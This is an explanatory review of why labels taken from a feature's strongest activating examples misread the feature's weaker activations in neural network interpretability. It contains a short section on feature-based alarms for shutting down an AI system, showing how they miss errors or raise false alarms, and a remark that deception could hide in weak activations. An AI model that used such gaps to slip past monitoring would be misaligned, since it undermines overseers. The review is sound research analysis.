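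Zhang and Wang rank examples because yes-or-no tests can miss a second meaning. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither. A description that mentions only Socrates will then get a perfect score, because the judge will correctly predict that the feature won't fire on any of the examples. For each of 80 artificial features, they compared the correct description with one that swapped the high and middle activations. The correct description scored higher for all 80 features with ranking, but for at most 22 with yes-or-no tests.

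They applied the ranking test to more than 28,000 features from over 600 autoencoders, and grouped the features by dominance, the average share of all activation that a feature contributes. The judge ranked the examples perfectly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The difference is small, but it appeared in about 65% of the autoencoders. In one design, BatchTopK, the rate of perfect rankings was 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant. Two of the seven designs, Gated and JumpReLU, showed no significant difference. The authors think this may only be because the settings used for those two designs left many features active at once.

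A wrong ranking can have causes other than a second meaning, the "hidden polysemanticity" in the paper's subtitle. The description could be bad because the language model that wrote it saw only strong examples. Or the feature could have one meaning and vary in strength for reasons that a short description leaves out. For example, "Arabic script" is an accurate name, but it doesn't help the judge rank three Arabic words.

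The difference between dominant features and the rest has stronger support. Zhang and Wang also trained 210 small autoencoders on artificial data in which they knew every concept, so they needed no judge, and the dominant features were again less specific to a single concept. This supports the comparison between groups but doesn't show how many features in a real language model have a second meaning.

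The study found another way a reasonable label can mislead. In an autoencoder for the model Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They look like separate features and rarely fire together, but when the researchers added each feature's direction to the model's activity, the effects on the output were nearly the same. Examples from any part of the activation range would have missed this overlap because they show only when a feature fires.

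### How common the problem is

The highest estimate is for neurons in image models. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* grouped each neuron's non-zero activations by strength and searched for the combination of concepts that best matched each group. Earlier methods of this type used only the top 0.5% of activations. About 85% of the neurons matched unrelated concepts at different strengths. This figure may be too high, because the search always returns the best match it finds, even when that match is poor.

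None of these studies has a comparable figure for neurons in language models, and their findings conflict on whether a neuron's different concepts occupy different parts of its activation range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in most of the polysemantic neurons it examined, the concepts had different average activations and overlapped only a little. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that the groups of tokens a neuron responds to overlap across levels of activation, although the very highest activations are less mixed.

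This disagreement matters because top examples hide a second concept only if it activates the feature more weakly. Sometimes both concepts produce strong activations. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows a neuron whose 50 strongest images include both people and brackets, and another that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. Anyone who looked at enough top examples would see that these neurons have two meanings. *DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting polysemantic units in image models, assumes that all of a unit's concepts appear among its strongest activations. It would therefore miss the dogs in the snow-and-dogs neuron unless the user made the set of top examples very large.

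Both kinds of neuron are probably common. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* itself shows a GPT-2 neuron whose concepts overlap completely, next to one whose concepts are partly separate. The studies also use different concepts, and broad news categories may separate where finer categories would not.

For autoencoder features, the problem seems smaller but still fairly common. On the odd-one-out test, about a third of features were coherent on average across the activation range, one in seven were hardly coherent at all, and more than half fell in between. Those figures come from 56 features in one small model.

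Any count also depends on what qualifies as a second meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things such as dice and poetry, from "faceted" ones, which respond to related things such as knives, forks and spoons. The paper describes this distinction as subjective. It matters most for weak activations, which in image models tend to match more general concepts. If a neuron responds most strongly to houses and weakly to buildings of all kinds, "house" is too narrow a name, but few people would say that the neuron has two meanings.

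*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper, argues that much of the disagreement comes from researchers using "monosemantic" for different properties. It proposes that a unit is monosemantic only if it corresponds to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation and splitting it further wouldn't improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By that standard, checking that a feature's examples look alike at all activation strengths is useful, but it doesn't show that the feature corresponds to a single causal variable.

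## Why the strongest examples look like one concept

A feature can fire mostly on one kind of text even though its 20 strongest examples all come from another. The same thing can happen when someone ranks any mixed group by a single number and reads only the top of the list. For example, men are about half of a town's adults, but nearly all of its 20 tallest adults will be men.

### The selection formula

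Suppose a feature responds to several concepts, and concept k accounts for a share π_k of the tokens on which it fires. Let S_k(t) be the chance that a token of concept k has an activation above t. Out of N activations, concept k then supplies about N·π_k·S_k(t) that are above t. Dividing concept A's number by the total for all concepts cancels N and gives

share of A above t = π_A·S_A(t) / Σ π_k·S_k(t)

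At t = 0 every S_k is 1, so the share is just π_A. To see what happens as t rises, compare A with one other concept, B:

(A's tokens above t) / (B's tokens above t) = (π_A / π_B) × (S_A(t) / S_B(t))

The relative frequency of the two concepts, π_A/π_B, is the same at every level t, but S_A(t)/S_B(t) can grow without limit as t rises. If B is a thousand times as common as A, then A outnumbers B among the examples that reach t whenever A is more than a thousand times as likely as B to reach it.

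One concept can make up most of a feature's strongest examples because its activations are usually higher or because they are more spread out. Suppose that activations for concept A follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and those for concept B follow one with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A's activations are higher on average, but only 0.13% of its tokens get above 8, compared with 2.3% of B's. If the two concepts are equally common, B will fill most of the top list.

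### An invented example

In this made-up example, a feature fires on 10,000 tokens. Of these, 500 belong to concept A, and their activations are normally distributed with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The other 9,500 come from assorted text, and their activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so raising the activation threshold by 1 leaves about 37% as many of them above it.

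| Activation above | Tokens of A | Other tokens | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| 2 | 500 | 1,286 | 28% |
| 4 | 498 | 174 | 74% |
| 6 | 454 | 24 | 95% |
| 8 | 250 | 3 | 99% |
| 10.6 | 21 | 0.2 | 99% |

The 20 strongest activations are those above about 10.6, and on average only about 0.2 of them would be something other than A. All 20 would be A in roughly four corpora out of five. Yet A makes up 5% of all activations, so 20 drawn at random would include one A on average. A accounts for about 30% of the total activation because its activations are stronger.

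The exponential distribution has the longer tail, so above about 14.4 the other text would outnumber A, but a corpus of this size almost never has a token that high. In a corpus a thousand times larger, the top 20 would start near 14.1, and about seven of them would be other text. So the same feature can seem to have one meaning in a small corpus and several in a large one.

*Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity* (Panov and Morozova, 2021) analyzes samples, such as stock returns, in which a few observations come from a distribution with a much longer tail. If those observations keep a fixed share of the sample as it grows, they eventually determine the maximum, however small the share. But if their share shrinks so quickly that their expected number stops growing, the ordinary observations determine it. Similarly, a rare concept can dominate a feature's top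 20 examples only if the corpus contains enough of it, since a concept that appears on three tokens can fill at most three places.

It isn't clear which shapes of activation distribution are realistic. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that a neuron's activations for any one concept are approximately normal, and that more than 90% of neurons in Llama 3.2 3B pass a test of this on each of five datasets. But the test allows the cumulative distribution to differ from a normal one by up to 10 percentage points anywhere. The top 20 of 10,000 activations are only 0.2% of the distribution, so a neuron could pass with almost any tail. The paper also reports average kurtosis between 3.2 and 4.0. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common, so these averages suggest somewhat longer tails than normal.

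Neurons in image models look simpler when only their highest activations are inspected. Mu and Andreas inspected those activations and judged that 31% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* reports a figure of about 85%, from a similar manual inspection of 128 neurons over their full activation range. The gap probably overstates the difference, because the full-range inspection counted a neuron as responding to related concepts only if its labels were related in all five of its activation bands. The paper also warns that these judgements are subjective.

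The mismatch can also be deliberate. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) argues that someone could build an image network in which a unit's top images don't match what it usually responds to.

### A direction at a slight angle

Suppose the top 20 examples of a feature are all about skiing, so the feature seems to be about skiing, but it also fires on something else. The formula doesn't explain why this happens. Several causes are possible, and they would put different examples in the middle of the activation range.

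Bricken and colleagues suggest that weak activations may be inconsistent because the autoencoder learned a direction at a slight angle to the one it should have found. Suppose the model represents skiing and hotels by two perpendicular directions, and the learned skiing direction is tilted 15 degrees towards hotels. The feature then picks up 97% of the strength of skiing in a passage (the cosine of 15 degrees) and 26% of the strength of hotels (the sine). If we leave out the constant b, a passage with skiing at strength 10 and no hotels activates the feature at 9.7, and a passage with hotels at strength 10 and no skiing activates it at 2.6. A passage with both at strength 10 activates it at 12.2.

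The top examples would therefore tend to be about ski hotels, while lower-ranked ones would include passages only about hotels. A reader should look for one or a few other concepts that recur and are unmistakable when they appear.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows how training can tilt a direction like this. Anyone training an autoencoder must choose, directly or indirectly, how many features should be active per token on average, a number called L0. The researchers made artificial data from five known concepts, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. One of the five tended to appear alongside each of the others. The autoencoder recovered all five concepts exactly with an L0 of 2, but with an L0 of 1.8, the features for the other four concepts each leaned towards the one that tended to accompany them. This happened even though the researchers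 had started the second autoencoder from the correct answer.

The tilt helps the autoencoder reduce its reconstruction error, which is what training rewards. In a larger version with 50 concepts, an average of 11 were present at once, but the researchers set L0 to 5. The trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while one with exactly the right features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. When too few features can be active at once, a skiing feature that also carries a little of "hotel" makes up for a hotel feature that has to stay off.

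Concepts that rarely occur together have the opposite effect. In the artificial data, a feature for one such concept contained a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter. A French poem that mentioned Harry Potter would then activate the feature less than it should, so some of the weaker examples would be good examples of French poetry.

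The researchers conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have an L0 that is too low, which would make tilted features very common. The evidence for this is less direct because nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so they looked for similar patterns in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B. They measured the tilt in the directions that the autoencoder uses to rebuild its input, but a separate set of weights determines when a feature fires. The feature would activate weakly on hotels only if those weights tilt the same way.

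### Interference between features

Even a direction at exactly the right angle can pick up other concepts. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but a model may represent many more concepts than that, which researchers call superposition. Some directions then have to overlap, and the overlapping features affect each other's predictions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this interference. A ReLU can remove the unwanted signal when the overlap is negative, but *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) notes that spurious activations become more likely as the overlap becomes more positive.

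Many small overlaps can add up. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.044, positively or negatively. If a token contains 20 other concepts, each at strength 10, together they typically raise or lower the skiing feature's activation by about 10 × 0.044 × √20, or 2.

Suppose skiing contributes 10, and the constant b is −6 to keep out most of this noise. A token without skiing then activates the feature only if noise adds more than 6, three times its typical size. This happens on about one token in 740, or about 13,500 times in a corpus of 10 million tokens. If skiing occurs on one token in 10,000, the corpus has only 1,000 real cases. More than 90% of the feature's activations would then be noise, but nearly all of the top 20 would be about skiing, because noise almost never produces activations that high.

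The weaker examples would be unrelated, such as a recipe, a legal notice and a line of code. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* found something like this among the weakest activations in the image classifier ResNet18. In 93% of cases, the lowest of five activation bands matched only a generic label such as "black or blue or grey", which is also what the paper's search for matching concepts returns for an untrained network. This happened in 37% of cases in the next band and almost never in the top three. The patternless activations in these neurons are therefore nearly all weak, and the middle of the range has some other explanation.

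Training affects which concepts share space in a model, so the interference between them isn't always random. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a small network that placed the word "Christmas" near the months it appears with, so that "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The weaker examples of a Christmas feature in such a network would probably include December texts unrelated to Christmas.

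*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that toy models usually don't put concepts that occur together in the same space, and more often combine concepts that rarely do. The mathematical reason is that when two overlapping concepts are both present, the network has to distinguish "both" from "one of them at double strength". That problem doesn't arise if the two never occur together. Bricken and colleagues make the same point about the neuron that best matched their Arabic feature. That neuron responded to a mixture of languages, which can share space with little interference because a passage is usually in only one language. Their Hebrew feature also fired weakly on other text, especially in other languages with their own scripts.

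*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found both arrangements in small networks, depending on how much room the network had. Networks with more room gave opposite directions to concepts that rarely occur together, and a ReLU removes the resulting interference.

When interference follows a pattern like this, the weaker examples can look just like those from a tilted direction, and reading more of them won't show which is the cause. One way to find out is to train another autoencoder on the same model with a different L0. A tilt should change or disappear because it is the autoencoder's error, while interference should mostly remain because it comes from the model itself. To choose the new L0, you could use the average overlap between an autoencoder's feature directions, a measure that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose. In their artificial data, this overlap was lowest when L0 was correct.

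### Weak activation as weak evidence

The weak activations may also not be mistakes. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes how we can think of a neuron for French text as adding up pieces of evidence and firing once the total passes a threshold. On this view, a strong activation means "almost certainly French" and a weak one means "possibly French".

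For the skiing feature, a weaker example might be "The powder was perfect this morning" or "We took the lift to the top". A person would also be unsure whether these were about skiing, because the powder could be make-up and the lift could be in an office block. The top examples would be passages full of ski vocabulary, since a very high activation requires several clues at once.

You can test this by adding clues. If the next sentence mentions ski boots, the feature should activate more strongly on later words, but more text about an office block should turn it off. Bricken and colleagues' DNA feature behaves somewhat like this. It sometimes misses the first tokens of a sequence, when the letters A, T, C and G could still be something else. Towards the end of a long sequence, which is almost certainly DNA, it is the only active feature.

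This explanation is less convincing for their Arabic feature. The share of Arabic text rises with activation, as it should if activation measures confidence, but a tilt or interference would also make it rise. And the preceding characters should seldom leave any uncertainty about whether the text is in Arabic script.

### A broad concept with narrow extremes

The feature may be about winter sports, with skiing activating it most. The weaker examples would then be about sledging, ice skating and curling. Unlike weak evidence, these examples would be unambiguous, and they would all fit a single broader name, so "skiing" would only be too narrow.

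*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* describes a neuron in an image model that responds to streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rises. Weaker activations also often cover the area around the object that strongly activates a neuron. Another neuron in the same study matches windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels. No reasonable broader name covers all three, so that neuron seems to have several meanings.

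*Neurons Speak in Ranges* describes a Llama neuron associated mainly with business news. Texts near the neuron's average activation for business stories are about things like a distiller's earnings. Texts near the upper end of its range for those stories are about technology companies, such as a rise in Oracle's sales. A reader who saw only the upper-end texts would probably call it a technology-business neuron. The paper shows three short texts for each part of the range, so the example illustrates the problem but gives little evidence of how common it is.

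Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from a feature's top examples miss more of its activating passages as activation falls, and that the misses increase faster than with descriptions written from other examples. The label may be too narrow a name for a single concept, or the feature may also respond to something unrelated, as when a neuron labeled "skiing" also responds to dogs. The only way to tell these cases apart is to read the missed passages and see whether a wider name covers them.

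More than one of these possible causes can be present in the same feature. For example, a winter-sports feature could be slightly tilted towards hotels and also pick up noise at its lowest activations. From strongest to weakest, its examples would then show skiing, skating, hotels, and finally no particular topic.

### Near-duplicate texts

The corpus can also make the top of the list look more uniform than the feature is. Web text contains many copies of the same press releases, licence notices and product descriptions. A feature has the same activation on the same token whenever the text before it is identical, so if one copy of a passage is in the top 20, its exact copies will be tied with it. Near-copies will usually have similar activations.

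Suppose one ski resort's advertisement appears on 15 websites and activates the feature very strongly. Its copies can take 15 of the top 20 places, although they account for only 0.15% of 10,000 activations. The top 20 then contain only six distinct examples. The label may describe the advertisement, for example "Alpine package holidays", when the feature responds to skiing in general.

Texts that follow the same template cause a milder form of this problem. Three of the Quora sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues quote for neuron 221 use almost the same words to ask for the meaning of a song, one each by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The questions differ, but they are much more alike than three random sentences about music would be.

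Researchers can remove copies by keeping one example from each group of near-identical passages. For the ski advertisement, that would free 14 places for other texts. It would make almost no difference in the invented mixture, because the 20 strongest activations would still come from the 500 tokens of A.

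## Whether weak activations matter

If a feature's weak activations barely affect the model's output, it may not matter that its label doesn't fit them. Researchers disagree about this. The best-known case is a feature that Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One of them fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fires, more weakly, on references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

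A program can recognise Arabic script from its characters, but it can't easily tell how closely a passage relates to a bridge. So the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, to rate roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations. Opus compared the feature's description with the highlighted text that had activated it, and gave one of four scores:

- **3**: the feature cleanly identifies the highlighted text.
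- **2**: the feature is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the words near it.
- **1**: the feature is only vaguely related to the passage, or related to a part of it away from the highlighted text.
- **0**: the feature is irrelevant to the whole passage.

The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand, then charted how often each score occurred at each level of activation. The texts that activated the feature strongly all fitted the description well, and the fit got worse as activation fell. Features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions followed the same pattern. They had picked all four features because their meanings were straightforward, so a typical feature might fit its description less well.

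The low scores didn't worry the researchers much. They expect very weak activations to mean little. They report that rounding small activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much to the autoencoder's error, and that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post written soon after the report, uses the same chart to argue that the feature's name is misleading. Opus rated the feature irrelevant to the text at the median activation. The name fits only at very high activations, which the author estimated by eye at less than 10% of the total, because Templeton and colleagues published the ratings as a chart without percentages. The author compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes something water does in extreme cases but leaves out nearly everything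 else about it.

If the author correctly read the median score as 0, at least half of the feature's weak activations are on text with no connection to the bridge, unless Opus was rating very strictly. The weak activations then wouldn't mostly be on related landmarks, because a passage about Alcatraz, for example, has some connection with the bridge and should score 1 or 2. "San Francisco landmarks" would therefore be a bad name for the feature too.

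### Counting activations or weighting them

One commenter under the post agrees that researchers shouldn't interpret features by their maximum activations, but objects to counting every activation equally. Removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones, so the commenter suggests weighting each activation by its size. Ordinary specificity is count-weighted, while the commenter's version is

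activation-weighted specificity = (sum of activations on the concept) / (sum of all activations)

The two can differ a lot. If a share s of the activations are on the concept, and these are on average r times as strong as the rest, then

activation-weighted specificity = s·r / (s·r + 1 − s)

Suppose 10% of the bridge feature's activations are about the bridge, and they are ten times as strong as the others on average. The count-weighted specificity is 10%, and the activation-weighted specificity is 1 / (1 + 0.9), or 53%, so by the weighted measure the name describes about half of what the feature does. For the activation-weighted figure to reach 90%, the bridge activations would have to be 81 times as strong as the others on average.

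Bricken and colleagues had already weighted activations this way for their Arabic-script feature and found that most of the total came from Arabic text. But 81% of that feature's activations were on Arabic by simple count, so the weighting had to offset a much smaller share of activations on other text than it would for the bridge feature.

The case for weighting is clear in their one-layer model but unproven for larger ones. They point out that larger models contain many linear pathways, and that effects must grow with activation when activations are small enough. A smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough range, so doubling a tiny activation should roughly double its effect. But the bridge feature's strongest activations aren't tiny, and half of Sonnet's layers must still process them before the model produces an output.

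Those later layers could make the weighting wrong in either direction. If a later neuron responds only to inputs above 6, an activation of 5 has no effect on it, and activation-weighted specificity overweights that activation. If another neuron has almost reached its highest output at 5, an activation of 10 adds very little, and the measure underweights weak activations. The commenter doesn't give figures for how much less harm removing small activations does.

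Weak activations could also matter in combination. In Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders, an average of up to 300 features are active on each token. The commenter, who accepts that small activations matter, suggests that the model could represent something like deception through weak activations of several features at once. If researchers had named each of those features after its strongest examples, none of the names would mention deception.

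The commenter also mentions some evidence against this idea. When Templeton and colleagues suppressed a feature for errors in code, the model read a program containing a bug and predicted the output of a correct program. This might be because that one feature carried most of the information about the bug, or because suppressing it so strongly overrode information from other features. They set the feature to minus five times its maximum, though its natural activation is never below zero, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the information it normally carries.

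Someone tracing how features combine can't ignore weak activations either. The commenter gives the example of a later feature that adds the bridge feature to one for positive sentiment. A researcher who understands only the bridge feature's strong activations can explain the later feature only when the bridge feature is strongly active.

### Steering and alarms

The post's author argues that the mismatch between a feature's name and its weak activations limits some uses of the feature but not others. In steering, a researcher sets the feature's activation by hand and watches what the model does. Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The name worked well for this purpose, and the text that activates the feature weakly didn't matter because the researchers held the feature at a high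 value.

Weak activations matter a great deal for an alarm, which reacts when a feature fires without changing the feature. The author's example is a rule that shuts down an AI system if the code-error feature fires too much. Templeton and colleagues found that this feature fires on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, but not on a misspelled word in ordinary English. The author says the feature also fires on many things that aren't code errors, so the rule would cause too many false alarms.

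A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program contains 1,000 errors, and the feature's activations on them are normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The feature also fires on 20,000 harmless tokens, where its activations are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1.

| Alarm goes off above | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
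|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 977 | 23 | 2,707 |
| 4 | 841 | 159 | 366 |
| 6 | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| 8 | 159 | 841 | 7 |

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the best of these five is 4, with 525 mistakes. If a missed error is 100 times as bad, the best is 2, where almost three in four alarms are false. At a threshold of 8, the label looks excellent because nearly every alarm flags a real error, but the alarm misses 84% of the errors. People who build alarms for dangerous behaviour will usually care most about misses, which pushes them towards low thresholds that include the weak activations, where labels are least reliable.

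The author suggests that researchers who only want to interpret a model could hide all activations below about half of a feature's maximum. The bridge feature would then appear only when the model is "strongly thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge". Whether this is useful depends on how many tokens have a feature above that level, which the author asks Anthropic to measure. If most tokens had none, the remaining labels might be accurate, but most of the text would have no labels.

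Changing the threshold doesn't help if the feature doesn't fire on the concept at all. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity, partly because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they tested the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. These sentences refer to the bridge very clearly, so they don't show how the feature responds to passing mentions. The post proposes searching a large corpus for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation on each occurrence, which would test more ordinary uses.

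### Forcing features to be on or off

If weak activations are mostly clutter, an autoencoder that couldn't produce them should have clearer features. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training networks in which every feature is either 0 or 1, so none can be weakly active. On each token, the network picks the k features with the highest activations, sets each positive one to 1, and sets everything else to 0.

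Most of their experiments used skip-transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. They trained binary and ordinary versions on SmolLM2-135M. The language model Llama 3.1 described 400 features in each network, then used each description to judge which passages, or which highlighted tokens, activated the feature.

The ordinary networks had the problem that Quirke and colleagues were trying to remove. One of their features fired inside the documentation text of Python programs in the top seven deciles of its activation range, but in various unrelated contexts in the bottom three. On the highlighted-token test, the binary features scored at least as well on average as the ordinary ones.

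But some of the binary features fired very often. In one layer, the most frequent one fired on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%. These frequent features tended to have low scores, and when the researchers weighted each score by how often the feature fired, the binary networks often scored lower than the ordinary ones.

A few low-scoring features that fire often can make the average score weighted by frequency lower than the plain average. If 99 features each fire on 1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one fires on 50% of tokens and scores 0.5, the plain average is 0.90 and the weighted average is 0.77.

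Quirke and colleagues think the information usually stored in weak activations moved into the frequent features. They suspect some polysemanticity can never be removed from neural activations, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. If they are right, weak activations aren't just noise, because the network stored that information in another way.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because a binary feature also loses the differences between strong activations, treating 5 and 50 as the same value. The frequent features might be making up for that loss instead. Templeton and colleagues describe rounding only the small values to zero, which preserves the differences between strong activations. That may be why it added little error, while the binary networks were noticeably worse at reconstruction.

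The result may also hold only for small models. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary network scored higher even after weighting, by 0.80 to 0.66 on the highlighted-token test and 0.70 to 0.67 on the passage test. The researchers still don't recommend binary features for most purposes.

Another of their results bears more directly on whether people can ignore activations that don't fit a clear label. They sorted the features of one binary network by score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of firings, and switched off one group at a time. The effect on the model's predictions was about the same for every group except two with very high scores. Across most of the scale, then, features that were hard to describe mattered about as much as easier ones. This result compares whole features, so the weak activations of a single ordinary feature might behave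 differently.

### A feature with two voices

A label can also fail when a researcher changes the strength of steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered several features over a range of strengths instead of checking one typical value. At every token they added a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity:

steered activity = original activity + c × direction

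A positive c pushes the model towards the feature, and a negative c pushes it away.

The top examples of one feature in the small language model Qwen3-1.7B often began with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so the researchers labelled the feature "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 12 answers to each question at every feature strength they tested.

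| Steering strength c | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Positive steering at +500 made the disclaimers much rarer, and the model started to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". If the label described what the direction does, steering should have made the disclaimers at least as common as before. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label was true of one range of strengths but not of the direction as a whole.

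The new voice was often barely coherent. With steering at +500, only 12 of the 96 answers had reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Most of the others kept repeating phrases about contemplation. A standard detector for broken text missed this because it checked only for single words repeated in a row.

The switch was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where a feature with a similar label produced a collective "we" voice at a strength of −200. The share of answers in this voice rose from 6% to 100%, while the share with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%. The same check for varied wording was passed by 89% of the answers. The "we" voice therefore appeared with a disclaimer in 61% of answers and without one in 39%.

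The "AI self-disclaimer" label for the Qwen feature may have been wrong from the start. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave four of the answers that most strongly activated the feature to two independent runs of Claude Opus 4.7, without saying where the answers came from. Both runs described the concept as introspective reflection on personal thoughts, and neither mentioned disclaimers. If the feature represents introspective reflection, a contemplative voice is much less surprising. The top examples also came only from Qwen's answers to the study's questions about itself, and examples from a broad corpus might have suggested a different label.

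The researchers then screened 50 Qwen features, including this one, for the same kind of switch, generating 12,000 answers in total. Their automatic rule flagged one feature, whose steered answers were repetitive junk, and missed the disclaimer feature. They found no other coherent case. Steering strong enough to change Qwen's voice usually made its text repetitive as well, so the researchers don't conclude that such switches are rare or estimate how often labels fail in this way.

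The steering strengths in this study also differ from natural activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose them to suit the length of the model's whole activity vector, which averaged about 1,577 in Qwen on the prompts they measured. Steering at +500 therefore adds a vector about a third that long at every token, whereas a feature normally fires on only some tokens. The clean result in Gemma needed a negative strength, but an autoencoder feature's activation is never negative. Setting the bridge feature to ten times its maximum is just as far from normal activation.

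Steering can show that a direction has different effects at different strengths, but not what a weak activation does in ordinary text. A more direct test would be to set only the bridge feature's weak activations to zero and measure how much the model's output changes. Researchers could then do the same for the strong activations and compare the total effects across a whole corpus. The totals matter because weak activations are much more common. If nine in ten of the feature's activations are weak, and each has a ninth of the effect of a strong one, the two groups have the same total effect.

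## How human raters are misled

If weak activations can matter, a good label has to fit both the weak and the strong ones. Someone who reads only a feature's top examples, however carefully, can't tell when a label doesn't fit the weak ones.

### Why every example agrees

Suppose a rater is reading the top 20 examples of a feature. The first three are about ski resorts, so the rater guesses "skiing" and checks the guess against the other 17. They all fit, and the rater becomes confident. The passages really are all about skiing, so the rater hasn't imagined the pattern, as the BERT annotators sometimes did with random sentences.

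The last 17 examples do little to test the guess, because a feature that also fired on dogs in the weaker half of its activations would produce the same list.

The rater also never sees passages that don't activate the feature. "Skiing", "winter holidays" and "sport" might all fit the top 20 examples. If the feature didn't activate on passages about football or Christmas markets, that would rule out "sport" and "winter holidays", but a list of top examples can't show this, so the rater's choice of name depends on taste.

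How a website presents a feature can add to the problem. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic names features after their top examples and highlights those examples. Visitors therefore already have a label in mind when they read the weaker examples.

### Less extreme test images

Experiments on image models have measured how well people can apply what they learn from extreme examples to weaker ones. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people understood 767 units in nine models. In each task, a paid online worker saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The worker then chose which of two new images activated the unit more, so random guessing would be right half the time.

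In the standard version, the two new images also came from the extremes of the unit's range. With photographs as the reference images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, and about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

They then repeated the experiment on two of the models, keeping the same reference images but using less extreme test images, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. An image at the 99th percentile is still a strong example, since only one image in a hundred activates the unit more. But in a set of a million images, 10,000 rank above it, and a person looking through the top examples would never get that far.

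Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and was lower still at the 95th and 85th. People did little better than chance at the 99th percentile when the reference images were generated by a program to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

Almost every unit became harder to understand, but the size of the drop was only weakly related to how well people had done on the easy version of the task. People could find a unit's most extreme images perfectly clear and still be confused by slightly less extreme ones. So a rater can't use the clarity of the top examples to judge how much of the activation range a label covers.

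The experiment doesn't show why people failed. The unit might respond to a different concept at those levels, as Oikarinen and Weng's snow neuron responds to dogs. Or the concept might be the same but harder to see, for example because the skier is small and half hidden by a tree.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair. It might be if the distribution of a unit's activations had a separate peak at the top, because the reference images might then come from that peak and the test images from another, and reflect different behaviour. They found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, so they expected both sets of images to reflect similar behaviour.

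A single peak in a chart of a feature's activations doesn't rule out a second concept. Suppose the activations for snow and for dogs are both normally distributed, with equal numbers of images and the same standard deviation. The combined distribution has two peaks only if the averages are more than two standard deviations apart. If snow's average is one and a half standard deviations higher, the chart has one peak, but most of the strongest activations still come from snow.

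### Right answers for the wrong reason

People can also pass this kind of test without recognising what activates the unit. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual set-up lets people rely on the general subject of the images instead.

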